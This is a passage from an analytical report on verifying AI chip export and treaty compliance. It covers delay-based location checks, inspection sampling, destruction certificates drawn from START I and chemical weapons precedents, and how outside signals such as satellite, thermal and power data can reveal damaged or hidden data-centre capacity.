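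*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a test in which 167 public measurement points placed an older Nvidia V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. A newer B200 was placed within 44 kilometres. These results cover only two accelerators. The method is precise enough to distinguish distant countries but not always neighbouring ones, since a circle of either radius around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. It cannot show that a node is in the right hall, so it can supplement an inventory count but not replace it.

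Coarse precision is also an advantage because operators may not want to reveal exactly where their machines are, and the strikes of 2026 gave them a good reason not to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that could work out its own position from the timing and report only that it is in a permitted area, so the trusted server would not learn even its approximate location. The device's identity key would have to be very hard to extract, and the paper describes key extraction as a weakness of location checks on existing hardware.

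People involved disagree about how ready such checks are. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do the tracking. His account is a recollection of a conversation, with nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both claims could be partly right, because a method may work on a few test chips and still be untested on millions.

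*5G CATS* describes a design that builds enforcement into the hardware, whereas existing schemes report a chip's location and leave the exporter or regulator to act if it is in the wrong place. Operators worried about sabotage have reason to be wary of this design, because if the mechanism can disable accelerators, a flaw in it or an intruder with access to it could affect every machine that shares it.

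### Privacy, cost and the law

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking location that a government could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
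| Short-notice return of randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location from response delay | High | Not invasive |

These ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates, so they can't be used as values of d in the sampling formula. The rating for on-site inspection assumes a competent inspector who does more than read labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods by measuring delays continuously, checking by video periodically, and visiting for risky exports or when something looks wrong.

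The fifth method resembles Shavit's proposed option of taking the sampled accelerators to a neutral site after removing their storage. This keeps inspectors out of the data centre and makes the owner's data and models easier to protect. It also puts valuable machines in transit, so it requires the same record of serial numbers at each end as an evacuation.

Staff are the largest cost of physical checks. Shavit assumed that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if the chips were brought to a central place. At that rate, a sample of 298 would take one person about three and a half months, and a sample of 25,900 would take 26 people a year of work. Shavit estimated that catching one large forbidden training run anywhere among ten million accelerators would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA employed in 2021. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that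 BIS could supply that many inspectors. They suggest using accredited private auditors because the $450 million that the administration requested for the bureau in 2027 would not fully close its shortage of resources, but no accreditation system exists yet.

The Chip Security Act, the US bill at issue in the dispute over tracking, would require the Department of Commerce to make exported accelerators carry a mechanism for detecting diversion within a year of the bill becoming law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as an acceptable mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, and that an owner who knows the date can prepare. The sampling rule supports this objection, because random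 selection on the day gives little protection if the owner has had months to prepare the whole warehouse.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass. If the bill becomes law in the form that Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department could choose inventories and leave out location signals. The department's rules would then determine whether inspectors arrived unannounced and switched the servers on.

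## Verifying that hardware reported as destroyed is destroyed

When an inspector asks about an accelerator missing from its rack, the operator may say that a fire destroyed it, or that it wore out and was scrapped. If the inspector accepts this and drops the accelerator from the count, nobody looks for it again. But it may be repairable or still work, since operators retire some accelerators just because newer ones are faster.

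Listing hardware as destroyed too early can be a serious mistake. If Yandex's account of its three supercomputers is true, an inspector who had listed them as destroyed after the October fires would have lost track of working machines just as they were moved from their recorded address.

Routine scrapping can also hide working accelerators. An operator that replaces 5% of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators each year writes off 5,000 of them. If one in ten of those still worked, 500 working accelerators a year would drop out of the records without a fire or a burglary.

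### The rule in a draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) proposes a rule that does not depend on the owner's word. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs. To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the accelerators are.

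Article V of the draft covers any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would give a central technical body a register of these groups, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. Each country would then send an updated register at least every 90 days. Broken, defective and surplus chips would still count as functional until the technical body had coordinated certification that they were destroyed. Nobody could destroy a chip without oversight, or salvage or resell its parts without the body's express permission.

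The rule puts the burden of proof on the owner, who can't remove hardware from the register just by reporting it destroyed. However, the register then overstates working capacity. If the fleet of 100,000 had its dead accelerators certified once every 90 days, about 1,230 of them, or 1.2% of the fleet, would be awaiting certification by the end of each period. For a treaty that limits computing, overstating capacity is safer than understating it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations for a single training run. By the same arithmetic, 500 H100s falsely reported as destroyed would need about 23 days.

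No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one does not yet exist. The draft also leaves the method of destruction and the certificate's contents to a technical annex that nobody has written.

### From failure report to certificate

Such an annex could copy much from the practice of older treaties. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* sets out the treaty's rules for getting rid of weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) apply the Chemical Weapons Convention's own rules.

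Suppose an accelerator stops responding and the operator, deciding that it isn't worth repairing, reports its serial number, its position and the time of its last finished job. The inspector cannot identify an accelerator electronically if it will not start, so he or she has to rely on its markings, and somebody may have put the label of a working H100 on an older chip. Under START I, inspectors confirmed the type of each missile and read its unique identifier before destruction began. If they could not tell what was inside a launch canister, the owner had to resolve the problem, if necessary by taking the missile out. For an accelerator, the equivalent is to remove the heat sink so that the inspector can compare the processor's markings with the maker's records.

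The accelerator then goes into a container with a numbered seal. At chemical weapons sites, inspectors may attach tags that reveal any attempt to remove or alter them. The inspected country must give written notice of the types and quantities in each shipment at least four hours before it leaves for the destruction plant, and inspectors check the load when it arrives. An accelerator should stay sealed while anyone is investigating why it failed, and under Article V the delay would not affect the count.

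Before an accelerator is destroyed, a tester tries it in a node that is known to work. If it starts and calculates correctly, the failure report was wrong, and any insurer that has paid for the loss will want an explanation. An accelerator that doesn't start may still be repairable, so a failed test is not enough to remove it from the register.

The inspector then watches the destruction, which must leave nothing that can be reassembled. START I required owners to crush, flatten, blow up or cut apart the main sections of a mobile missile. When they cut up a launcher or bomber, most of the cuts had to avoid the assembly joints, because sections separated at a joint can be rejoined. The chemical weapons rules, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, define destruction as an "essentially irreversible" process. An accelerator meets that standard only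 if the processor is beyond use, because a broken circuit board may still carry an intact chip.

The remains need checking as well. OPCW inspectors may examine the end product and the mutilated metal parts. Under START I, the pieces of a bomber normally had to stay in view of satellites for 90 days. Satellites can't see a crushed chip, so the operator would have to keep the remains in a sealed bin, in view of a camera, until the inspector released them. Weighing the remains can also reveal missing hardware. If 400 accelerators of 2 kilograms each go in and 760 kilograms of scrap come out, 40 kilograms are missing, the weight of 20 accelerators.

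The inspector and the operator's representative sign the certificate only after that, and the register then changes. START I followed the same order. The leader of the inspection team and an escort from the host country signed a factual report of what the inspectors had seen, and the missile counted against the treaty's limits until the procedure was complete.

### What a data-erasure certificate covers

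Companies that dispose of servers often receive a certificate already, but it is usually about the data. NIST, the US standards institute, sets out the practice in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published in final form in September 2025 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). The public draft describes three methods and identifies the concern as "the recorded data rather than the media itself". NIST's announcement of the final version defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort".

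| Method | Protection of the data | The device afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Against simple recovery through the normal interface | Usually still usable |
| Purge | Against the best laboratory techniques | Potentially reusable |
| Destroy | Against the best laboratory techniques | Can no longer store data |

One way to purge a drive is to erase the key that encrypts its contents, which can take a fraction of a second and leaves the drive working. A certificate can therefore give strong assurance that the data on a machine is unrecoverable even though the machine still works. Even "destroy" refers only to the storage, so a certificate for a server may cover its shredded drives even if its eight accelerators go to a new owner.

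The standard certificate is still a useful starting point. *What is a Certificate of Destruction?*, by the erasure software vendor BitRaser, lists what NIST's sample certificate should contain, including the device's model, maker and serial number, the method, how the result was verified, the date and place, and a signature. A destruction certificate for an accelerator should add the markings on the processor, the seal numbers, the last test result, the weight of the remains and the signature of a witness who doesn't work for the owner. Anyone relying on an existing certificate should first find out which component its serial number belongs to.

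### Burnt halls and unreadable labels

After a fire or a drone strike, nobody can follow this procedure from the beginning. Suppose a hall burns down and the records list 1,000 accelerators in it. Inspectors find 620 with readable serial numbers, 250 processors with no readable markings, and no trace of the other 130.

Inspectors can certify each of the 620 accelerators as destroyed once they have witnessed the destruction of its remains. The 250 unmarked processors show that 250 more accelerators burned, but not which of the 380 still missing they were. The register should therefore record "250 destroyed, identity unknown" and keep all 380 serial numbers on a watch list. If an accelerator with one of those numbers later responds to a remote query or turns up at a repair firm, the fire did not destroy it. Because a shattered board can leave several pieces, inspectors should count a part that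 appears only once in each accelerator, and check that the remains are of the right model.

For the last 130 machines, the best evidence is the rack map, the final telemetry and the power readings for the hall. Together these can show that the machines were probably running there an hour before the fire, but not that they were still inside when it spread, so the register should list them as unaccounted for. If the building is unsafe to enter, everything in it stays on the register as "not yet inspected".

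START I had separate rules for weapons lost in an accident and weapons disabled beyond repair. If the owner judged that a weapon had been lost in an accident, it notified the other side, and the weapon stopped counting toward the treaty's limits from the actual or assumed date of the loss. A weapon disabled beyond repair still had to go through elimination, including inspection. The stricter rule suits a burnt data hall, where most of the machines are disabled. The accident rule would be too generous for accelerators because they are small and easy to sell, and because large operators write them off every week, whereas countries seldom lose missiles.

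New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced START I, was more lenient. According to an official analysis hosted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, disabling a weapon beyond repair meets the requirement for elimination, and "beyond repair" includes cases where repair would be too expensive to be practical. Cost is a poor test for accelerators, because an operator that cannot buy new chips may pay for a repair that another would refuse.

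The Chemical Weapons Convention required a country that lacked full information about weapons it had transferred or received between 1946 and 1970 to declare what it still knew and explain why it could not give the rest. An operator with gaps in its hardware records after a fire could do the same, and an inspector would learn more from that than from a complete list that included guesses.

### Accelerators sent back or taken apart

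Sending an accelerator back to its maker counts as a transfer, even if everyone expects the maker to scrap it. The dispatch record, the seal number and the maker's receipt remain as evidence. The maker may scrap the accelerator, keep it for study, or repair it and send it to another customer. Until the maker reports which, the register should list it as "with maker, condition unknown" and count it as functional. If a repaired accelerator comes back with a new serial number, the maker has to link that number to the old one, or the records will show one accelerator lost and another gained.

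Article V would slow returns to the maker, because a country would have to give 14 days' notice of every planned transfer and wait for approval, except in emergencies. The fleet of 100,000 accelerators replaces about 96 a week, so nearly 200 would be waiting at any time if every replaced unit went back. The annex, which has not been written, could allow standing approval for sealed, regular shipments to a known repair centre.

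Boards that someone has stripped for parts are harder to verify, because the serial number may be on the board while the computing happens in the processor. An inspector who watches a machine crush a labelled board with no processor on it does not learn what happened to the processor. Weighing may not help either, since one chip is a small part of the weight of a full bin. The remaining evidence is the bare board, the repair ticket and perhaps the serial number of the accelerator that received the part. The certificate should list the main parts that were present. If the processor is missing, the register should keep the accelerator as "board destroyed, processor unaccounted for".

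Chemical weapons inspectors face a similar risk that somebody has changed the contents of a declared shell that is still in storage. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries maintain their weapons under monitoring before destruction, but not replace the chemical agent or the munition's body. A comparable rule for accelerators would let technicians clean a written-off board and replace its fan, but not remove its processor or memory without permission.

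### A balance for one site

These entries are used in the yearly stock calculation, which now subtracts a disposal only if somebody has certified the destruction. The unexplained difference is any gap between the calculated stock and the closing count. The figures for the site with the burnt hall might be as follows.

| Entry | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 50,000 |
| Receipts | +6,000 |
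| Transfers out, including returns to makers | −1,200 |
| Certified destroyed, including 620 from the fire | −2,100 |
| Expected closing stock | 52,700 |
| Closing count | −52,320 |
| Unexplained difference | 380 |

The 250 unmarked processors account for most of the difference, leaving 130 unexplained. The inspector should report both numbers, because the 250 come from a count of remains and the 2,100 from certificates. Clerical errors could hardly explain the 130, since an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about nine mistakes in the year's 9,300 entries, and some would cancel out. If the missing processors were all working H100s, they could reach the draft agreement's training limit in about 90 days.

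A difference of zero between the expected stock and the closing count would not prove that the hardware was destroyed. If an operator obtains a false certificate and sells the accelerator, both figures fall by one and still match. Auditors would need records from other sources to detect this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes surprise audits that compare a chip registry with factory output, customs and shipping papers, and the purchases of large cloud companies. A serial number that appears on a destruction certificate in March and in customs papers in June would expose the fraud.

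*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a registry, much like Shavit's directory, that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Combined with the operators' certificates, the registry would make it possible to calculate the same balance for a whole country. This would reveal a machine that went missing between two sites, even if both sites' records were correct.

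### Cost, waste and secrecy

Supervised destruction can be expensive. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention reports that destroying more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons took 2,053 inspections, and that protecting people and the environment made the work much harder and costlier than expected. Accelerators contain no nerve agent, so destroying them would avoid most of that expense. If two inspectors could witness a month's scrap from the fleet of 100,000 in a day, they would spend 24 working days a year between them. Small operators would pay more per accelerator unless they shared a destruction site. Inspection regimes can also get cheaper with experience. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), the New START regime was less costly and complex than START I's, although it kept the database, notifications and inspections.

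The objection about waste is stronger. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each, so destroying 500 that someone could have repaired might waste as much as $16 million. NIST's draft gives reuse and the environment as reasons to purge a storage device instead of destroying it. But Article V lets the owner of a broken accelerator repair it, or store it and leave it on the register, instead of destroying it. Recyclers could also recover the metals from destroyed accelerators, much as New START let owners reuse the pieces of a launch canister after 60 days on display. The rule is hardest on repair shops that keep old machines running with parts from broken ones, because they would need permission for work they now do freely.

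Operators may also object that inspectors would learn their customers' secrets, and manufacturers may object that the certificates, taken together, would show which of their products fail most. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information. START I allowed owners to remove a missile's guidance electronics before inspectors arrived, and an operator could similarly remove and purge a server's drives before an inspection. To address the manufacturers' objection, the certificates could be kept confidential.

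A register of where every large group of accelerators is located is more dangerous to leak, because it could also be used as a list of targets. The parties to START I kept the coordinates and site diagrams they exchanged classified. Classifying the register would keep it from arsonists, but a rival government would still receive it under the treaty. Scher and colleagues even count this as a benefit, because gathering chips at declared sites would make it easier for other countries to disable them if a government kept breaking the agreement. An insurer or lender who only needs to know which machines are gone can avoid this problem by asking for certificates that list serial numbers but not addresses.

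## Seeing damage or missing capacity from outside

A destruction certificate requires a witness on site, but rival governments, journalists and insurers still waiting for permission to enter have to judge the site from a distance. They may want to know whether the building is damaged, the machines are idle or the accelerators are destroyed. The same fire can cause all three, so observers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

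| Signal | Damaged building | Idle site | Destroyed accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light images | Yes, if the damage is on the outside | Seldom | No |
| Heat images | Sometimes | Yes, at the moment of the image | No |
| Electricity use | No | Partly, since a fall has several possible causes | No |
| Network traffic | No | Weakly | No |
| Company statements | Yes, if true | Yes, if true | Only if somebody tested the machines |
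| Informants | Yes | Yes | Only if they examined the machines |

### What a picture of the roof shows

In July 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. Amazon's service page did not confirm this, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Bloomberg then compared the Guard's photographs of two sites, at Zallaq and Askar, with images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon* reports that Adam Farrar, a geospatial intelligence specialist, confirmed damage at both sites but said the images did not show its extent. His assessment does not fully support the article's title, which means that, according to the satellite images, Iran did destroy the data centres.

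Sentinel-2's images have a resolution of ten metres, so each pixel covers 100 square metres. If a rack and its share of the aisle take up 3 square metres, one pixel of roof could cover 33 racks, or about 1,000 accelerators at 32 per rack. Two American companies, Planet Labs and Vantor, sell much sharper images, but Clubic reports that they restricted their coverage of the conflict at the US government's request. An insurer therefore can't count on being able to buy a good image of a war zone.

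Even a sharp satellite image shows only the outside of a building. *Ground Truth* (2026), by SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, identified clear damage to the roof of an Amazon site in the UAE in early March and rejected descriptions of the site as "scorched to the ground". Amazon's internal account said that 14 racks were out of operation in one UAE building, a number that images of the roof could not have shown.

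Images are better at checking claims about construction, which matters when an owner says a damaged site is ready again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data centre at Ajman, in the UAE, with images of the site. On 21 April 2025 the builder reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The builder may have meant something else by "steel structures". At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. In both cases the disputed objects were large and outdoors. Images of a new roof and a row of chillers would show that a building could be running again, but not whether it contained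 accelerators.

### What heat adds

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a thermal camera can show whether a site is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt data-centre unit with a reported start date of October 2025. Ordinary photographs showed cooling equipment across the roof, but thermal images showed that the roof was uniformly cold. SynMax concluded that the unit had no power yet.

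Satellites can do something similar. SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image that showed cooling systems and substations running in Rockdale, Texas. Both companies sell such surveys and have an interest in presenting them well. Another limit is that the heat of a bitcoin mine looks much like the heat of an AI cluster, and the Rockdale site belongs to a bitcoin miner.

A roof that was warm last week and is cold now is good evidence that the machines have stopped, but it doesn't show why. A warm roof is weak evidence that the hardware is intact, because a hall where one accelerator in twenty has died gives off nearly as much heat as before.

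### Searching for capacity nobody has declared

An outsider may also be looking for accelerators that an owner has reported as destroyed but is running somewhere else. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable from orbit, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

Large clusters are easier to recognise from outside than small ones because of their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.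 A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt figure comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be detected, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

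Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure rests on a single analysis. In their view, it shows that a site of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest detectable size, because more effort or an intelligence agency's equipment might reveal smaller ones.

There are also reasons to think the figure is too optimistic. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, which would probably put it above 10 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can pick out even very large data centres without already knowing where to look. Searching a country for data centres is harder than recognising one in a picture. A classifier that checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

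All these estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the larger ones to be difficult to hide. Construction is often the best time to look for a hidden site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reaches this conclusion about data centres on the seabed, where heat would seldom reveal a finished site but outsiders could track the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Seismic sensors near a suspected underground site might pick up the vibration of its cooling machinery. They only work at close range, so they can confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a whole country.

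A search from outside has almost no chance of finding smaller losses. The 130 accelerators missing from the burnt hall in the earlier example would draw about 130 kilowatts, and the United States has millions of commercial electricity customers that draw roughly that much. A watch list of serial numbers is more likely to find them.

### Chips with an owner but no address

Sales records can show who owns AI chips even when nobody knows where the chips are housed. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had traced only about 3 million chips, 15% of the total, to specific buildings.

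Epoch AI has since mapped more sites, and by 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This figure measures computing power rather than number of chips, so it doesn't mean that the share of located chips has tripled.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound would hold only if every known owner could show where its chips were, because a known owner can also have an undeclared site. At least 12.7 million chips had a known owner but no identified building.

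Nor can ownership figures reveal destruction. Epoch AI bases them mainly on sales, so a chip that burnt last month still counts.

### Network traffic, statements and informants

Network traffic gives outsiders limited evidence of damage, because accelerators communicate over the site's internal network during training. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the traffic that outsiders might see, such as downloads of training data, as modest and intermittent. If a site's public services stop responding, the machines may have stopped working, or a digger may have cut a network cable.

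Company statements can reveal more, since the operator knows which machines respond, but it also has customers to reassure. Amazon, for example, took nearly 36 hours to name drones as the cause of its March outage. Suppliers' records offer a partial check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using them to find hidden sites, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. After an attack, orders for transformers would suggest damage to the building, while orders for accelerators might mean either losses or an expansion.

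Informants are the only outside source who may have seen the accelerators. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and cite strong precedent for both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that whistleblowers will remain useful if a developer splits its work among many small clusters, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Both could be right, since one willing technician is enough but a site with five employees may not have one. The value of an informant's testimony also depends on their job, since a guard can describe the fire but a technician who tested the boards afterwards can say how many still worked.

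### What a fall of 5 megawatts can mean

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts when every machine is busy, and 5% of its accelerators are destroyed. If the power for their servers and cooling falls in proportion, the meter reading drops to 95 megawatts. If everything except the dead chips kept running, the reading would drop by only about 2.5 megawatts, because Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone.

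Ordinary changes can have the same effect. In the table, the computing equipment uses 80 megawatts at full load, and cooling and other overheads add 25%.

| What happened | New reading |
|---|---|
| 5% of the accelerators are destroyed | 95 MW |
| 6.25% are idle, and idle machines draw a fifth of full power | 95 MW |
| Cooler weather reduces the overhead from 25% to 19% | 95 MW |
| 5% are destroyed, and spares that were switched off replace them | 100 MW |

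The last row is the most awkward for an observer, because the accelerators are gone and the meter hasn't moved.

Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centres at 60–80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. For this site that would be anywhere from 60 to 80 megawatts, a range four times as wide as the loss. An observer with the site's own history can do better. Suppose the daily average normally varies with a standard deviation of 4 megawatts because of workload and 2 because of weather. If the two are independent, the combined figure is

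√(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 megawatts.

A fall of 5 megawatts is then unremarkable on any one day. If the days are also independent, the average over eight days has a standard deviation of about 1.6 megawatts, so the fall is more than three standard deviations.

By then the observer can be fairly sure that the site is using less power, but not why. A tenant moving its work elsewhere would look the same on the meter as sabotage, and another year of readings from that meter would not distinguish the two. A larger drop would not distinguish them either. The Yandex site at Sasovo shut down completely, but its supercomputers survived, according to the company.

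An observer without a meter has much less information. Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power partly from the number and size of its cooling units, and expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the true value is 100 megawatts, that range runs from about 71 to 140 megawatts. The method also measures installed equipment, so the estimate would not change if accelerators failed while the chillers on the roof stayed in place.

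### What cooperation adds, and what operators can refuse

The 5-megawatt fall is much easier to interpret if the operator shares a separate power reading for each hall. If the site has 20 equal halls and one drops to zero while the others stay steady, the weather is an unlikely cause. The observer can then ask the operator to run that hall at full load for an hour, at a time the operator did not choose. The reading would recover if the machines were only idle, but not if they were destroyed. Spare machines could also restore the reading, so the test narrows the possibilities but does not replace a hardware inspection.

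Cameras at the loading bays would show whether accelerators left the building before or after a fire. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that an operator might keep unreported chips in a declared server room, or in a secret room at a declared site. Satellites would not reveal either, so the paper's proposal that inspectors compare the building with its design plans would be useful here. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what governments have told it and to plan inspections, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes. Outside signals of damage are likewise probably most useful for deciding which hall to visit first.

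Operators have good reasons to limit what they share. An inspector doesn't need model weights or customers' data to tell whether an accelerator works, and tenants' names are often confidential. Minute-by-minute power readings could show a competitor when a large training run starts and stops, although Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify the work from power use if the operator was trying to disguise it. Electrical drawings and camera positions would help an attacker, and so would a prompt public report of which halls an attack had missed.

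Most of these objections concern who receives the information and when. Daily totals for each hall, sent in confidence to an insurer or inspector, would reveal little about a tenant's work but would still show if a hall had stopped operating. If an operator refuses every test, that doesn't prove the accelerators are destroyed, but outsiders have no reason to record them as working.
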